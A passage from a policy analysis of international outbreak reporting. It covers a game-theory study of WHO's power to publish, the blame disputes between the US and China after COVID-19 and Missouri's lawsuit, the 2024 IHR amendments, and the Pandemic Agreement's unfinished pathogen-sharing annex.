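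Ge considers whether IHR 2005 had already given states more reason to avoid bans, since ignoring WHO's advice on barriers might damage their reputations. She doubts it, because that advice has been unclear and inconsistent.

The model depends heavily on WHO knowing as much as the leader does. Ge acknowledges that it applies only where WHO can detect the outbreak. Even with the power to publish, WHO cannot reveal facts it does not have, such as whether patients in Wuhan were infecting one another in early January 2020.

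The appendix also contains a mistake, because its upper limit on the other states' fixed costs is too high. With the numbers above, the limit would allow costs of about 1, but once costs passed about 0.44, those states would no longer find it worthwhile to respond to every report with both aid and a ban. The main argument survives if the costs are small.

### What Ge found in WHO's outbreak reports

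The model predicts that the reform increased reporting mainly by isolated countries, since integrated ones already had good reason to report. To test this, Ge collected 2,874 Disease Outbreak News reports from January 1996 to May 2020 and counted them for 151 countries in each year up to 2019. She left the 2009 influenza out of her main analysis because repeated updates on so many countries could have dominated the counts. She measured a country's isolation by how far its voting in the United Nations General Assembly placed it from the United States, and compared how reporting changed after 2005 in more and less isolated countries.

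Reports on isolated countries rose relative to reports on the others. In her two simplest versions of the analysis, each additional unit of distance from the United States went with an increase of about 8 per cent after 2005. When she allowed each country to follow its own trend over time, the estimates rose to about 30 and 38 per cent. (These percentages apply to the number of reports plus one, which she used because almost three-quarters of her yearly country totals were zero.)

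The larger estimates need some caution because, as Ge's results table shows, they don't adjust for changes affecting all countries in a given year. If WHO began publishing more about every country after 2005, some of that increase could be mistaken for an effect of isolation. The 8 per cent estimates include the adjustment and are more reliable, but they describe a fairly small change, since the average country had only one report a year.

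Ge also tested other explanations. The result held when she controlled for outbreaks recorded in a separate medical database, which suggests it was not caused by isolated countries having more outbreaks after 2005. These countries' number of reports per outbreak fell, so the increase did not come from more updates on the same outbreaks. The increase was larger for diseases that pose a high risk to travellers than for vaccine-preventable diseases, which fits the idea that governments were responding to the threat of bans. It also appeared too quickly for better laboratories and hospitals to be a likely cause.

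Reporting rose among states politically distant from the United States, Britain, France or Germany, but not among those distant from China or Russia. Ge attributes the difference to who imposes travel bans on whom. In 2020 and 2021, countries distant from the United States and its allies faced more COVID-19 travel bans, while countries distant from China and Russia faced fewer.

On this account, WHO's power gives Western governments earlier warnings while putting most of the pressure on states outside their political camp. Ge suggests that those states accepted it because they also wanted warnings from others and would have lost WHO's other services by leaving. But this finding is not fully independent of the main result. Countries that vote unlike the United States often vote like China or Russia, so Ge may partly be measuring the same division twice.

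### What the counts cannot show, and whether reporting got faster

The number of Disease Outbreak News reports on a country is an indirect measure of its government's openness, because WHO chooses what to publish. Quah, Jin and Hammer (2026) warn in *Reporting trends and seasonality in the World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News* that the reports are selective press releases and an incomplete record of the world's outbreaks. If the number rises, the government may have become more open, or WHO may have become more interested in the country.

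Ge tried to deal with this by removing reports that gave no sign of government cooperation, and she got similar results. But her test for cooperation is generous. A report counts if it mentions that WHO is supporting local authorities, even if the government admitted the outbreak only after WHO had found it. Late reports also count as much as prompt ones, and a count of published reports cannot include outbreaks that governments hid successfully.

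It is also hard to say whether the legal reform caused the increase. Ge dates the change from 2005, two years before IHR 2005 entered into force, because SARS had already shown governments that WHO would speak without their consent. That is plausible, but it gives more credit to what WHO did in 2003 than to the rule that later authorized it. The epidemic may also have persuaded governments that hiding outbreaks was dangerous or shameful. Ge found that isolation still mattered after she allowed for a change in norms, but she had to measure support for those norms indirectly, through the strength of each country's rule of law.

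For a warning system, the speed of reports matters more than their number. In *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues estimated the time from an outbreak's first symptoms to its discovery and to the first public announcement. Earlier work had found an improvement of 6.2 per cent a year, but they found little further progress between 2010 and 2014, although IHR 2005 was by then fully in force. These results fit both a one-time improvement when the rules changed and a gradual one from better technology that later levelled off.

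*Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak Reporting* offers some support for the second explanation. Where people have internet access and a free press, an outbreak is harder to hide, so officials have less to gain by trying. The same logic underlies WHO's power to speak first, except that here local journalists and patients make the outbreak public.

Another study seems at first to contradict this. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks in global health surveillance systems associated with country transparency?* compares the dates of WHO's reports with those of ProMED, the outbreak-watch service that later carried news of the Wuhan cluster. ProMED reported outbreaks about four days earlier on average, and the gap narrowed significantly after 2003. But the odds of a longer gap were about ten times as high in countries with free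 civil liberties as in countries without them.

The gap depends on when ProMED hears of an outbreak as well as on when WHO reports it, so a longer gap in free countries doesn't show that they conceal more. ProMED may hear sooner where people can speak freely, which makes the official report look late, while under censorship both reports may arrive late and close together. According to the study, the sharp drop in 2003 may also have produced spurious results, so the narrowing is weak evidence that the rules worked.

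West Africa's Ebola epidemic is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that WHO's power to speak first deters concealment. IHR 2005 had been in force for almost seven years when Guinea reported its first cases, but the three worst-hit countries, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, consistently played down the epidemic, according to PreventionWeb's *Preparedness efforts for health threats*. Doctors Without Borders, a medical charity, publicly warned of an "unprecedented epidemic" on 31 March 2014, but WHO took more than four months after that to declare an emergency. A government that saw this delay had little reason to fear that WHO would quickly contradict it.

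## What blame is, and how it affected rule-making after COVID-19

Trade and travel barriers are not all that a government may fear when an outbreak becomes known. In 2020 American politicians accused China of causing the pandemic, Chinese officials pointed back at the United States, and Missouri sued China for damages. In the same months governments agreed to review how the world had responded to COVID-19, and some of them soon wanted a treaty. To judge whether the accusations got in the way, it helps to separate five things that people call blame:

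- saying what caused the harm, as an epidemiologist does when tracing cases back to one hotel guest
- condemning someone for doing wrong
- claiming compensation
- deflecting criticism at home onto somebody else
- demanding an inquiry

Strictly, blame means publicly holding a state, company or body at fault. Condemnation always does this, but an inquiry or a finding of liability may not. An inquiry establishes facts and may clear everyone. Liability is a legal duty to compensate, and the law sometimes imposes it on people who did nothing wrong. Governments in a quarrel tend to lose sight of these distinctions, because one that is asked about causes may respond as if it had been condemned.

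### Accusations between the United States and China

On 12 March 2020 Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, suggested on Twitter that the US Army might have brought the epidemic to Wuhan. Within a week President Trump was calling COVID-19 the "Chinese virus". Both remarks were literally about where the disease came from, but most people heard them as accusations, even though an outbreak can start in a country without its government being at fault. Governments also argued over whether the virus reached people from an animal or through a laboratory accident. That is a factual question, but they treated it as an accusation because a laboratory accident would put particular scientists and officials at fault.

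To condemn someone, an accuser must also claim that the person knew better or could have acted differently. American officials said this about China's silence on transmission between people. Trump similarly accused WHO of being slow and too deferential to China. He suspended American funding in April, and on 18 May, the day the World Health Assembly opened, he gave WHO 30 days to commit to major reforms or lose the money permanently.

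Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore look for scapegoats, "pass the buck", keep awkward subjects off the agenda or switch to the popular side. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), who build on Weaver, describe a blame game as an exchange between "blame makers" and "blame takers".

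The theory fits the events of 2020 well. The American president faced an election and a rising death toll, so he had an obvious reason to draw attention to China and WHO. Chinese leaders faced public anger over the first weeks in Wuhan, so they had a reason to welcome the claim that American soldiers had brought the virus there. But an accusation that helps the accuser can still be true, and the Independent Panel, which had no electoral motive, also found fault with both China and WHO.

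Weaver's argument also suggests why it would be hard to win support for a pandemic treaty. Voters can blame a politician who gives away vaccines or money during a pandemic, but they won't notice a pandemic that the treaty prevented. Politicians also take less risk at home when they accuse another government than when they accept a duty towards it.

### Claims for compensation

The idea of holding China legally responsible for an outbreak is older than COVID-19. Reader, in *The Case Against China* (2006), used SARS to argue for an international tribunal that could hear such claims after the event. SARS was not on the list of diseases in IHR 1969, so he first had to find another duty that China had broken. He relied on the right to health in a human rights treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, and on the rule that states must carry out their treaties in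 good faith. He argued that China's secrecy laws did not excuse it, because a state may not use its own law to justify breaking a treaty.

Reader also suggested that so many states had reported SARS that reporting might have become a duty under customary law, the unwritten rules that states come to treat as binding. This is the weakest part of his case. Other states' reports, which might have created the duty, began in March of the same epidemic, so China could hardly have breached it in January.

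He conceded that nobody could show that honest reporting would have prevented the global outbreak. He still considered the cover-up a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the harm for the law to count it, and cited an estimated cost to the world economy of about $40 billion.

Under Reader's proposal, a state would pay only if it had acted in bad faith. It would owe nothing if it lacked the resources to report an outbreak, or if it reported promptly and then failed to contain the disease. This test is close to the distinction between concealing an outbreak and being unable to report or contain it, and it would make prompt reporting a defence. The proposal would do little about governments that avoid bad news by not looking for outbreaks, since they would have nothing to conceal.

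Governments never created such a tribunal. On 21 April 2020 Missouri instead filed a lawsuit in an American federal court against the Chinese state, the Communist Party, three national ministries, Hubei Province, the city of Wuhan and two scientific institutions. It accused them of creating a public nuisance, engaging in abnormally dangerous activity, allowing the disease to spread and hoarding protective equipment. American law gives foreign states immunity from most lawsuits. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri’s COVID Suit*, an appeals court let only the hoarding claim proceed, because private businesses can also hoard. Missouri therefore could not win damages for concealment itself.

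The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Memorandum and Judgment* of 7 March 2025 awarded Missouri $24,488,825,457. In it, Judge Stephen Limbaugh found that China had run "a deliberate campaign to suppress information" in support of its hoarding of protective equipment. He accepted that by 25 December 2019 two Wuhan hospitals were quarantining staff who might have been infected, and that by 27 December there was evidence of transmission within families. But on 31 December officials said they had found no obvious signs of transmission between people.

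If these findings are right, someone in Wuhan was concealing transmission rather than waiting for better evidence. But no defendant appeared in court, and the judge accepted Missouri's evidence as true because nobody had disputed it. Some of it came from the US State Department and congressional staff, neither of which was a neutral source.

Transnational Litigation Blog objects that the judge treated nine defendants as one. Local officials may have known about transmission without telling the central government, and a 2020 American intelligence report found that they hid information from Beijing. Huang had described the same problem in 2003. The damages are also weakly supported. The judge added $8.04 billion in tax revenue lost or expected to be lost between 2020 and 2051 to about $123 million in extra spending on equipment, then tripled the total, as competition law permits. He did not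 discuss how to separate the effects of hoarding from other causes, such as Missouri's own delay in telling people to stay at home.

Mississippi won a similar default judgment for more than $25 billion in November 2025. Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025) predicts that neither state will collect, because foreign states' property has its own immunity. China's foreign ministry rejected Missouri's award as an attempt to "shift the blame", according to The Independent's *Missouri plans to seize assets to make China pay a $24.5 billion* (2025).

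The Wuhan city government, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences sued Missouri back, filing a complaint in Wuhan on 30 April 2025, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *China's Covid Countersuit*. They accuse the state of defamation and want a public apology and a reported 356.44 billion yuan, roughly twice Missouri's award, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese court hears Covid-19 defamation case against US state of Missouri*. The court held a hearing on 30 October 2026. Some Chinese defendants have asked for the Missouri judgment to be set aside, but Missouri says the request is too late, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Corona-Klage in Wuhan*.

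### Australia's call for an inquiry

On 19 April 2020 Marise Payne, Australia's foreign minister, called for an independent international review of where the virus came from and how governments had handled it, including how open China had been. Prime Minister Scott Morrison then suggested giving health investigators powers like those of weapons inspectors. China responded as if Australia had already found it at fault, although calling for an inquiry does not in itself assign blame.

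In late April the Chinese ambassador suggested in a newspaper interview that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef. On 12 May China suspended imports from four Australian abattoirs, and on 18 May it announced duties of about 80 per cent on Australian barley. Restrictions on wine, coal and lobster followed later in the year. China gave technical reasons for these measures, and its barley investigation dated from 2018, so the call for an inquiry can't be the whole explanation. Given the ambassador's warning, though, it very likely contributed. In November 2020 Chinese diplomats also gave Australian journalists a list of grievances that included the call.

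### The resolution of May 2020

While China and Australia quarrelled, the European Union gathered support for a resolution on COVID-19. The World Health Assembly's *Draft Resolution on a WHA73* (2020), dated 12 May, lists Australia as a co-sponsor alongside the EU, Britain, New Zealand and Zambia. The Wire reported that the number of backers had grown to 62, including India, Indonesia and Russia. It later rose to more than 130. On 19 May, the day after China announced the barley duties, the Assembly adopted the resolution, WHA73.1, by consensus and with China's support.

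WHO's *Seventy-third World Health Assembly* records that the Assembly asked the Director-General to begin an "impartial, independent and comprehensive evaluation" of the international response that WHO had coordinated. The evaluation was to cover WHO's powers, how IHR 2005 was working, WHO's part in the wider United Nations effort, and what WHO had done and when. The Assembly did not list any government's conduct as a subject or name any country as being at fault. In a separate clause, it asked WHO to help find the animal source of the virus so that similar events would be less likely. It also called on all members to give WHO timely and accurate information, which IHR 2005 already required.

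The timing was vague too. The evaluation was to start "at the earliest appropriate moment", which allowed for the later date President Xi favored. He supported a comprehensive review once the pandemic was under control, Devex reported. The United States also backed the resolution, with caveats, according to Pink Sheet's *Global Response To COVID-19 Promises Equitable Access, Independent WHO Probe*. The published US reservations concerned patents and reproductive health rather than China.

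Keeping an awkward subject off the agenda is one of Weaver's tactics for avoiding blame, and nearly every government had a reason to use it here, but the subject was raised anyway. PAHO's *Historic health assembly ends with global commitment to COVID-19 response* (2020) describes an evaluation of the global response that would cover more than WHO's performance. Health Policy Watch reported that the Director-General, under attack from Trump, made the same point. The Independent Panel later criticized China, WHO and the many governments that wasted February 2020. Its inquiry resulted from a resolution that accused nobody, and Australia probably could not have obtained such a broad inquiry on its own.

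### The treaty talks, 2020 to April 2025

Charles Michel, who chaired the meetings of EU leaders, proposed a pandemic treaty in November 2020. On 30 March 2021 Michel, WHO's Director-General and more than twenty national leaders endorsed the idea in a joint article. The national leaders included those of Britain, France, Germany, Indonesia, Kenya, South Africa and South Korea. The American and Chinese presidents did not sign.

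On the same day, 14 governments complained that an international study of the virus's origin, carried out with China, was long delayed and lacked access to original data. Britain, Norway and South Korea supported both the complaint and the treaty. Their governments evidently thought they could criticize China and still negotiate with it.

The United States also had ordinary reasons to hesitate. The Biden administration wanted to amend IHR 2005 first, and a treaty normally needs the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate. The Assembly held a special session from 29 November to 1 December 2021, just after countries had imposed travel bans on southern Africa over Omicron. The EU wanted a commitment to a binding treaty, but the United States and some others would not commit in advance. As a compromise, the Assembly created a negotiating body to draft "a WHO convention, agreement or other international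 instrument", which let governments start work before settling its legal form. The United States and China both joined the consensus.

The questions closest to China's conduct in January 2020 went largely into separate talks on IHR 2005. In January 2022 the United States proposed changes there that would have let WHO act on unofficial reports without first consulting the affected state. It also wanted governments to share genetic sequences when they notified WHO. The treaty negotiators spent most of their time on other matters:

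- Access to pathogens and vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia had stopped sending samples of H5N1 influenza to WHO's laboratories, because foreign companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Developing countries now wanted a guaranteed share of vaccines, drugs and tests in return for samples, and a draft of February 2023 would have given WHO a fifth of production to distribute. Governments with large drug industries resisted a firm obligation.
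- Manufacturing know-how. Poorer countries wanted duties to pass on technology, while richer ones insisted that companies should share it only on agreed terms. Negotiators were still arguing about this in the last days of the talks.
- Money. Developing countries wanted new funds for the work the treaty would require, and donors preferred existing ones.
- Prevention. The EU wanted detailed duties to watch for diseases in animals, and poorer governments worried about paying for them.

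The phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" in the 2023 draft would have required more of states with greater resources, whatever they had done in the pandemic, even though it sounds more like an allocation of fault than any other phrase in the draft.

The talks missed their deadline of May 2024, and negotiators agreed on a draft only on 16 April 2025. Think Global Health called the negotiations "circuitous and often fractious" and found the resulting obligations weakest on financing and technology transfer, two of the subjects that had divided rich and poor countries. In explaining why governments began the talks, WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025) cites gaps and inequities in the response to COVID-19. WHO had good reason to leave China's conduct out of a press release, but the disputes between rich and poor countries support its explanation.

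Much of the blame in these talks was directed at rich countries, which many poorer ones faulted for buying up vaccines in 2021. Ted Folkman, a lawyer quoted by Transnational Litigation Blog, asked whether a Chinese court should then have been able to judge the United States for hoarding vaccines. Governments that accused China of hiding a danger were thus accused themselves, and the accusation against them bore directly on what the treaty should contain.

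### Whether blame blocked agreement

People who think blame prevents agreement usually argue that accusations destroy the trust negotiators need, make reporting an outbreak look like an admission of guilt, and drive states out.

The first months of the pandemic support the claim about trust. In March 2020 the foreign ministers of the G7, a group of rich democracies, failed to issue a joint statement because the United States insisted on the term "Wuhan virus". The UN Security Council took until 1 July to back a ceasefire in the world's conflicts during the pandemic, mainly because the United States and China could not agree on whether to mention WHO. Its members finally left WHO out and, as with WHA73.1, reached agreement by omitting what governments were accusing each other about. Blame delayed the agreement by months and removed some of its content, but didn't prevent it. In the treaty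 talks, distrust between rich and poor countries probably slowed progress more than the quarrel over Wuhan did, since it concerned promises about future vaccines that one side doubted the other would keep.

Reporting an outbreak can look like a confession, depending on what accusers condemn. Blaming China because the disease began there gives the next government with an outbreak a reason to hide it, whereas blaming China for its silence lets the next government avoid the same charge by reporting, as under Reader's rule. Accusers in 2020 mixed the two. Missouri, in its original complaint, condemned both the spread of the disease and the handling of information, and people who used the term "Chinese virus" were blaming a place. South Africa still reported Omicron promptly in November 2021, and other countries responded with travel restrictions rather than condemnation. But one report by a country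 that nobody had accused is weak evidence that blame doesn't discourage reporting.

In July 2021 a senior Chinese health official rejected WHO's plan for a second phase of the study into the virus's origin. Accusations against China may have made cooperation look like an admission of guilt. But a government with something to hide would also have refused, so the refusal alone doesn't show China's motive.

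The United States, which had done most of the accusing, left WHO, while China, the accused state, stayed in WHO and in the talks. The US president cited WHO's handling of the pandemic when he ordered the withdrawal in January 2025. The usual argument, that blame drives out the accused, overlooks how hard it is for a government to defend staying in an international body after telling its own voters that the body is to blame for their losses. American complaints about the size of US dues and about sovereignty also contributed, so blame was only part of the reason. The remaining governments finished the draft within three months of the order.

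### Whether blame helped

The opposite argument is that blame creates demand for rules and makes them harder to refuse. The first effect is harder to attribute to blame. Australia made its call on 19 April 2020 and the EU had a draft resolution by 4 May, so the call may have added urgency. But reviews had also followed the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and the Assembly would very likely have ordered one for COVID-19, which was far worse. The treaty's sponsors could point to the pandemic's deaths and economic damage without blaming anyone.

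The American proposals of January 2022 are better evidence that blame affected rule-making. They closely match the complaints about the first weeks in Wuhan, and two years of condemning China's silence plausibly made the US government keener to write rules against it. The complaints may have affected what governments asked for, but they did not shorten the deadline for notifying WHO.

Refusing a review did become politically damaging for China in May 2020. Russia and India were among the resolution's co-sponsors, so blocking it would have left China isolated and made it look afraid of the result. But China also had other reasons to agree, because the resolution accused nobody and let the review wait. China treated Australia differently, which suggests that a broad coalition with a neutral text could get it to agree to a review when a single accuser could not. By contrast, refusing the treaty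 in 2025 seems to have done the United States government little political harm at home, where the president could present the refusal as standing up to the organization he blamed.

### Why China did not change course as it had in 2003

In April 2003 China's leaders admitted mistakes within about three weeks of the first open criticism from WHO. Reader took this as a sign that China responds to international pressure. In February 2020 the central government replaced the party leaders of Hubei and Wuhan, but it never admitted that China had withheld information from other countries. In June it published a long defence of its record.

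One difference between SARS and COVID-19 is that in 2003 China could still satisfy its critics by letting experts into Guangdong and counting patients in military hospitals. By the spring of 2020, it was too late to recover the weeks lost in January, and admitting fault would have helped anyone suing for damages.

The critics had also changed. Reader had noticed that China could dismiss condemnation from some sources as biased. In 2003, much of the pressure came from WHO and a Chinese army surgeon. In 2020, the loudest critic was the United States, a rival power whose own response was failing and which was also attacking WHO. Chinese officials could tell their public that the Americans were looking for a scapegoat, and they had enough evidence to make the claim believable.

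China had admitted fault over SARS before the main negotiations on IHR 2005 began. After COVID-19 it admitted no fault to other states but still joined the consensus in May 2020 and December 2021. Neither decision required China to accept any account of what its officials had known in January 2020.

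## What states agreed in 2024 and 2025, and what binds them

Joining a consensus to adopt a text can require very little of a government. Judging whether governments made useful rules while they were blaming one another therefore means also checking whether the text is in force, whether the states that matter most have accepted it, and whether they obey it.

The states that matter most for outbreak reporting are those where a dangerous disease is likely to appear or be identified, those whose companies make vaccines, and those that fund WHO. China and the United States both fall into more than one of these groups.

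### The 2024 amendments

The World Health Assembly amended the IHR 2005 by consensus on 1 June 2024, the last day of its annual meeting, after talks that had nearly collapsed. Governments had by then dropped much of what they had proposed. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) sets out the adopted changes.

The most prominent is a higher level of alarm. When the Director-General declares a public health emergency of international concern, he must now also decide whether it is a "pandemic emergency". For that, a communicable disease must meet four conditions:

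- It is spreading widely to and within several countries.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, including disruption to travel and trade.
- It requires rapid, equitable and closely coordinated international action, involving whole governments and societies.

A high risk is enough to meet each of the first three conditions, so the Director-General does not have to wait for hospitals to fill up. A higher-level declaration might have moved some of the governments that did little in February 2020. But it would probably not have come sooner, because WHO's emergency committee was divided that January even over the ordinary declaration. WHO's recommendations remain advisory at either level.

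Each government must now have a National IHR Authority to coordinate how the rules are carried out at home. This could help in countries where the focal point is a junior office that other ministries ignore. But notifications still go through the focal point, and a minister can still insist on clearing them first.

The amendments also create a Coordinating Financial Mechanism to help countries, especially poorer ones, pay for surveillance and laboratories. It will analyse needs, identify funding sources and seek voluntary contributions, but no government has to pay a fixed amount into it.

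In 2022 the United States proposed a committee to monitor compliance. Governments instead created an implementation committee that includes every state bound by the rules and meets at least once every two years. It deals mainly with cooperation and finance. It must work in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" way and cannot penalize a government for hiding an outbreak.

The changes to notification are small. The 24-hour deadline still runs from the end of a government's assessment, but three other provisions are a little stronger:

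- Under Article 8, a government that lacks the information to complete the Annex 2 test "should" keep WHO advised and consult it. Before, it "may" have done so.
- Under Article 10, if a government refuses to work with WHO on assessing an event, WHO "should" share what it knows with other states when the risk is large enough. Before, it "may" have done so.
- Annex 2 now specifically mentions clusters of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause among the events that officials must assess.

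The addition to Annex 2 fits both the Guangdong pneumonia of 2003 and the Wuhan cluster of 2019, but IHR 2005 already required officials to assess such events. The new wording only makes it harder for them to claim they misunderstood. The change from "may" to "should" in Article 10 is probably more useful, because it gives WHO's staff text they can cite when a government asks them to stay silent. They must still judge whether the risk is large enough to justify sharing information.

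States did not adopt two American proposals that closely matched the complaints about Wuhan. WHO must still consult the affected state before acting on an unofficial report, and governments have no new duty to send genetic sequences when they notify WHO of an outbreak.

Governments did little about the travel and trade restrictions that discourage countries from reporting outbreaks. A country facing such restrictions can now request consultations through the Director-General as well as directly from the government that imposed them. Whatever the two governments tell each other stays confidential unless they agree otherwise. Confidentiality may make disputes easier to settle, but it also spares a government embarrassment when it can't justify its restrictions.

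WHO dates the current text of the rules from 19 September 2025, when the amendments entered into force for most states, but they do not apply everywhere. Rebel News reports that they took effect in Canada only on 19 May 2026. Earlier changes had already left governments with slightly different versions of the rules. WHO (2024) explained in its September notice to governments, *International Health Regulations (2005)*, that amendments adopted in 2022 did not bind the states that had rejected them.

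### The Pandemic Agreement

A committee of the Assembly voted on the Agreement on 19 May 2025. According to Health Policy Watch's *Country after country endorses pandemic agreement in enormous show of support*, 173 member states had lined up to speak in its favour, but Slovakia insisted on a vote. Reuters' *World Health Organization members vote in favour of global pandemic agreement* (2025) attributes the demand to Slovakia's prime minister, a COVID-19 vaccine sceptic who wanted his country to challenge the text.

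The committee approved the Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to 0, with 11 abstentions. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) lists the abstainers as Bulgaria, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Italy, Jamaica, the Netherlands, Paraguay, Poland, Russia and Slovakia. The other 59 of WHO's 194 members, including the United States, did not vote. The full Assembly adopted the Agreement by consensus the next day, so no member formally objected, but this does not mean every government supported it. That same day, the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., accused WHO in a video message to the Assembly of giving in to pressure from China.

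The text that WHO (2025) published contains these main duties:

- **Prevention and surveillance:** Governments must draw up plans to prevent outbreaks, detect them early and manage the risks of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.
- **Research:** They must have policies for including terms in publicly funded research contracts that promote fair access to the resulting products.
- **Manufacturing:** They must promote the transfer of technology, but only "as mutually agreed".
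- **Supplies:** During a pandemic they must consider setting aside part of what they buy for countries in difficulty.
- **Money:** They must maintain or increase their own funding "as necessary" and work to raise more for developing countries.
- **Reporting:** They must report periodically on how they are carrying out the Agreement.

Many of these duties depend on a government's resources, national law or circumstances, so a government that did very little could often defend itself by pointing to its budget. The qualifications are also fair to poor countries, which can't build surveillance systems without the resources to do so.

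Disagreement over surveillance weakened the wording. GHTC's *Pandemic Agreement Briefer* (2025) reports that the United States and the European Union wanted ambitious duties, while African governments resisted them over affordability and fairness. According to Third World Resurgence, richer countries then suggested a separate annex on prevention and surveillance, which most developing countries also opposed. The compromise was non-binding guidance. African governments may also have wanted to avoid scrutiny, but their request for money to carry out the duties suggests that cost was a serious concern.

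The Agreement adds no duty to notify WHO of an outbreak and no penalty for concealing one. It requires plans for communities to report unusual events to authorities within their own country, and it leaves international notification to IHR 2005. The parties will decide at their second meeting on a mechanism to support implementation, which must be non-punitive and can make only non-binding recommendations. Two governments that disagree about what the Agreement requires can go to arbitration only if both consent in writing, so one accused of hiding an outbreak could refuse.

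Article 22 of the Agreement gives WHO staff no authority to change a country's laws or policies, or to require lockdowns, vaccination or travel bans. This addresses a common fear about the treaty, but it also means WHO could not force a government to lift a travel ban that punished another country for reporting an outbreak.

In the treaty's preamble, states express deep concern about inequities that hindered access to COVID-19 products, reflecting poorer countries' complaint about vaccines. They also acknowledge "serious shortcomings" in the handling of health emergencies, without attributing them to anyone. The preamble leaves out the complaint about China's silence and does not mention late reporting by any government.

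### What countries get for sharing a virus

The Agreement's most specific promise concerns vaccines, treatments and tests. Under Article 12, in a pandemic emergency each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its output as it is produced. The manufacturer would donate at least 10 per cent of its output, and WHO could buy the rest of its share at affordable prices. A company making 50 million doses a month would aim to offer WHO 10 million, at least 5 million of them free. WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need.

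This promise is not yet in effect because governments still have to write the annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). Access means laboratories and companies can obtain samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and benefit-sharing means the countries that supply this material receive some of what others develop from it.

The dispute goes back to 2007, when Indonesia refused to send H5N1 influenza samples to WHO's laboratories. Other countries needed the samples, but Indonesia announced its refusal and was not concealing an outbreak. American officials argued that IHR 2005 required Indonesia to send them. Their argument had a weak basis in the text, which requires governments to send information such as laboratory results but does not mention virus samples.

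In 2011 the Assembly settled the dispute with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries send samples of potentially pandemic influenza to WHO's laboratory network. Vaccine makers that receive the samples sign contracts with WHO and choose from a list of commitments, such as donating part of their production or selling it at an affordable price. Companies that use the network also help pay for it.

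The framework covers only influenza, so it did not apply to COVID-19. Its contracts also depend on companies wanting physical samples, but vaccine makers could start work on COVID-19 from the sequence published on 11 January 2020. If a company can download a sequence anonymously, WHO may not know the company used it and has little means of asking for vaccines in return. Article 12 requires the new system to address both "traceability measures and open access to data", so negotiators have to decide which databases to recognize and whether users must identify themselves.

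States also disagree about contracts with manufacturers. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly all the regional groups that spoke at the September opening of the eighth round of talks wanted standard contracts. The EU opposes them, and its chief negotiator has called the demand a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had committed to.

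African governments have gone further and proposed a "federated model", in which countries or regions would keep control of their pathogen samples and data (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). A manufacturer would need both a benefit-sharing contract with WHO and an agreement with the country or region that held the data.

This would make it much harder for companies to take the data and give nothing in return, but it could also slow them down. In January 2020, WHO published its first protocol for a laboratory test two days after the virus's sequence became public. If test makers had first needed permission from the country where the outbreak began, that country's government would have had another way to delay the response.

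But some evidence supports the demand for benefits. African countries reported more meningitis after WHO and others began supplying vaccine to countries that reported it, so a reliable promise of help might also speed up the sharing of viruses. Pakistan argued similarly at the ninth round that countries would share quickly when they could see what they would receive in return.

The 20 per cent target applies only once the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, but a country facing a new disease needs help weeks earlier. Article 12 requires the annex to include benefits for lesser international emergencies, but does not set an amount. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, quotes a delegate from a developing country who said that such countries could not accept a duty to share pathogens without benefits at these early stages. Ramakrishnan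 writes for Third World Network, an advocacy group that generally supports developing countries in these talks, but the delegate's point is reasonable.

The same article describes a proposal that could create a new duty to notify. Many countries, particularly richer ones, want governments to tell WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential, and then to share samples and sequences on request. The EU worries that a government might identify such a pathogen and keep quiet because nobody is in immediate danger. Other governments want to assess the risk before deciding whether to notify. They argue that scientists may find a virus in a remote animal population where it threatens no one.

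The proposed time limit would be stricter than the one in IHR 2005 because it would start when a laboratory identified the pathogen, rather than when officials finished assessing an outbreak. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost all of the COVID-19 virus by 2 January 2020. If that had counted as identification, China would have had to tell WHO about the virus by 3 January, eight days before the sequence became public. Other laboratories would then have known what to ask for, although a duty to notify would not by itself have given them the sequence.

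Governments largely agree on the order of steps: assess the risk and identify the pathogen, notify WHO, share the material and sequence through authorized bodies, and label both so that people can trace them. They have not agreed that any of these steps should be legally required. They are still arguing about which pathogens to cover, and many developing countries want a closed definition so that they know exactly what they are promising.

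The Assembly had asked for the annex by May 2026. Negotiators missed that deadline and asked for another year, with the option of finishing earlier at a special session (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). The ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text, though the Brazilian co-chair reported "significant progress" on both access and benefits (Boursorama, 2026). Further rounds will run from 11 to 15 January, 15 to 19 February and 15 to 25 March 2027, and governments hope to adopt the annex in May 2027.

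Even then the Agreement would bind nobody until 60 parties had ratified it. Greenup and Morich (2025) warned in *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted* that this could take years. The Assembly has urged governments to follow the relevant parts voluntarily if a pandemic emergency occurs in the meantime.

### Who left WHO and who rejected the amendments

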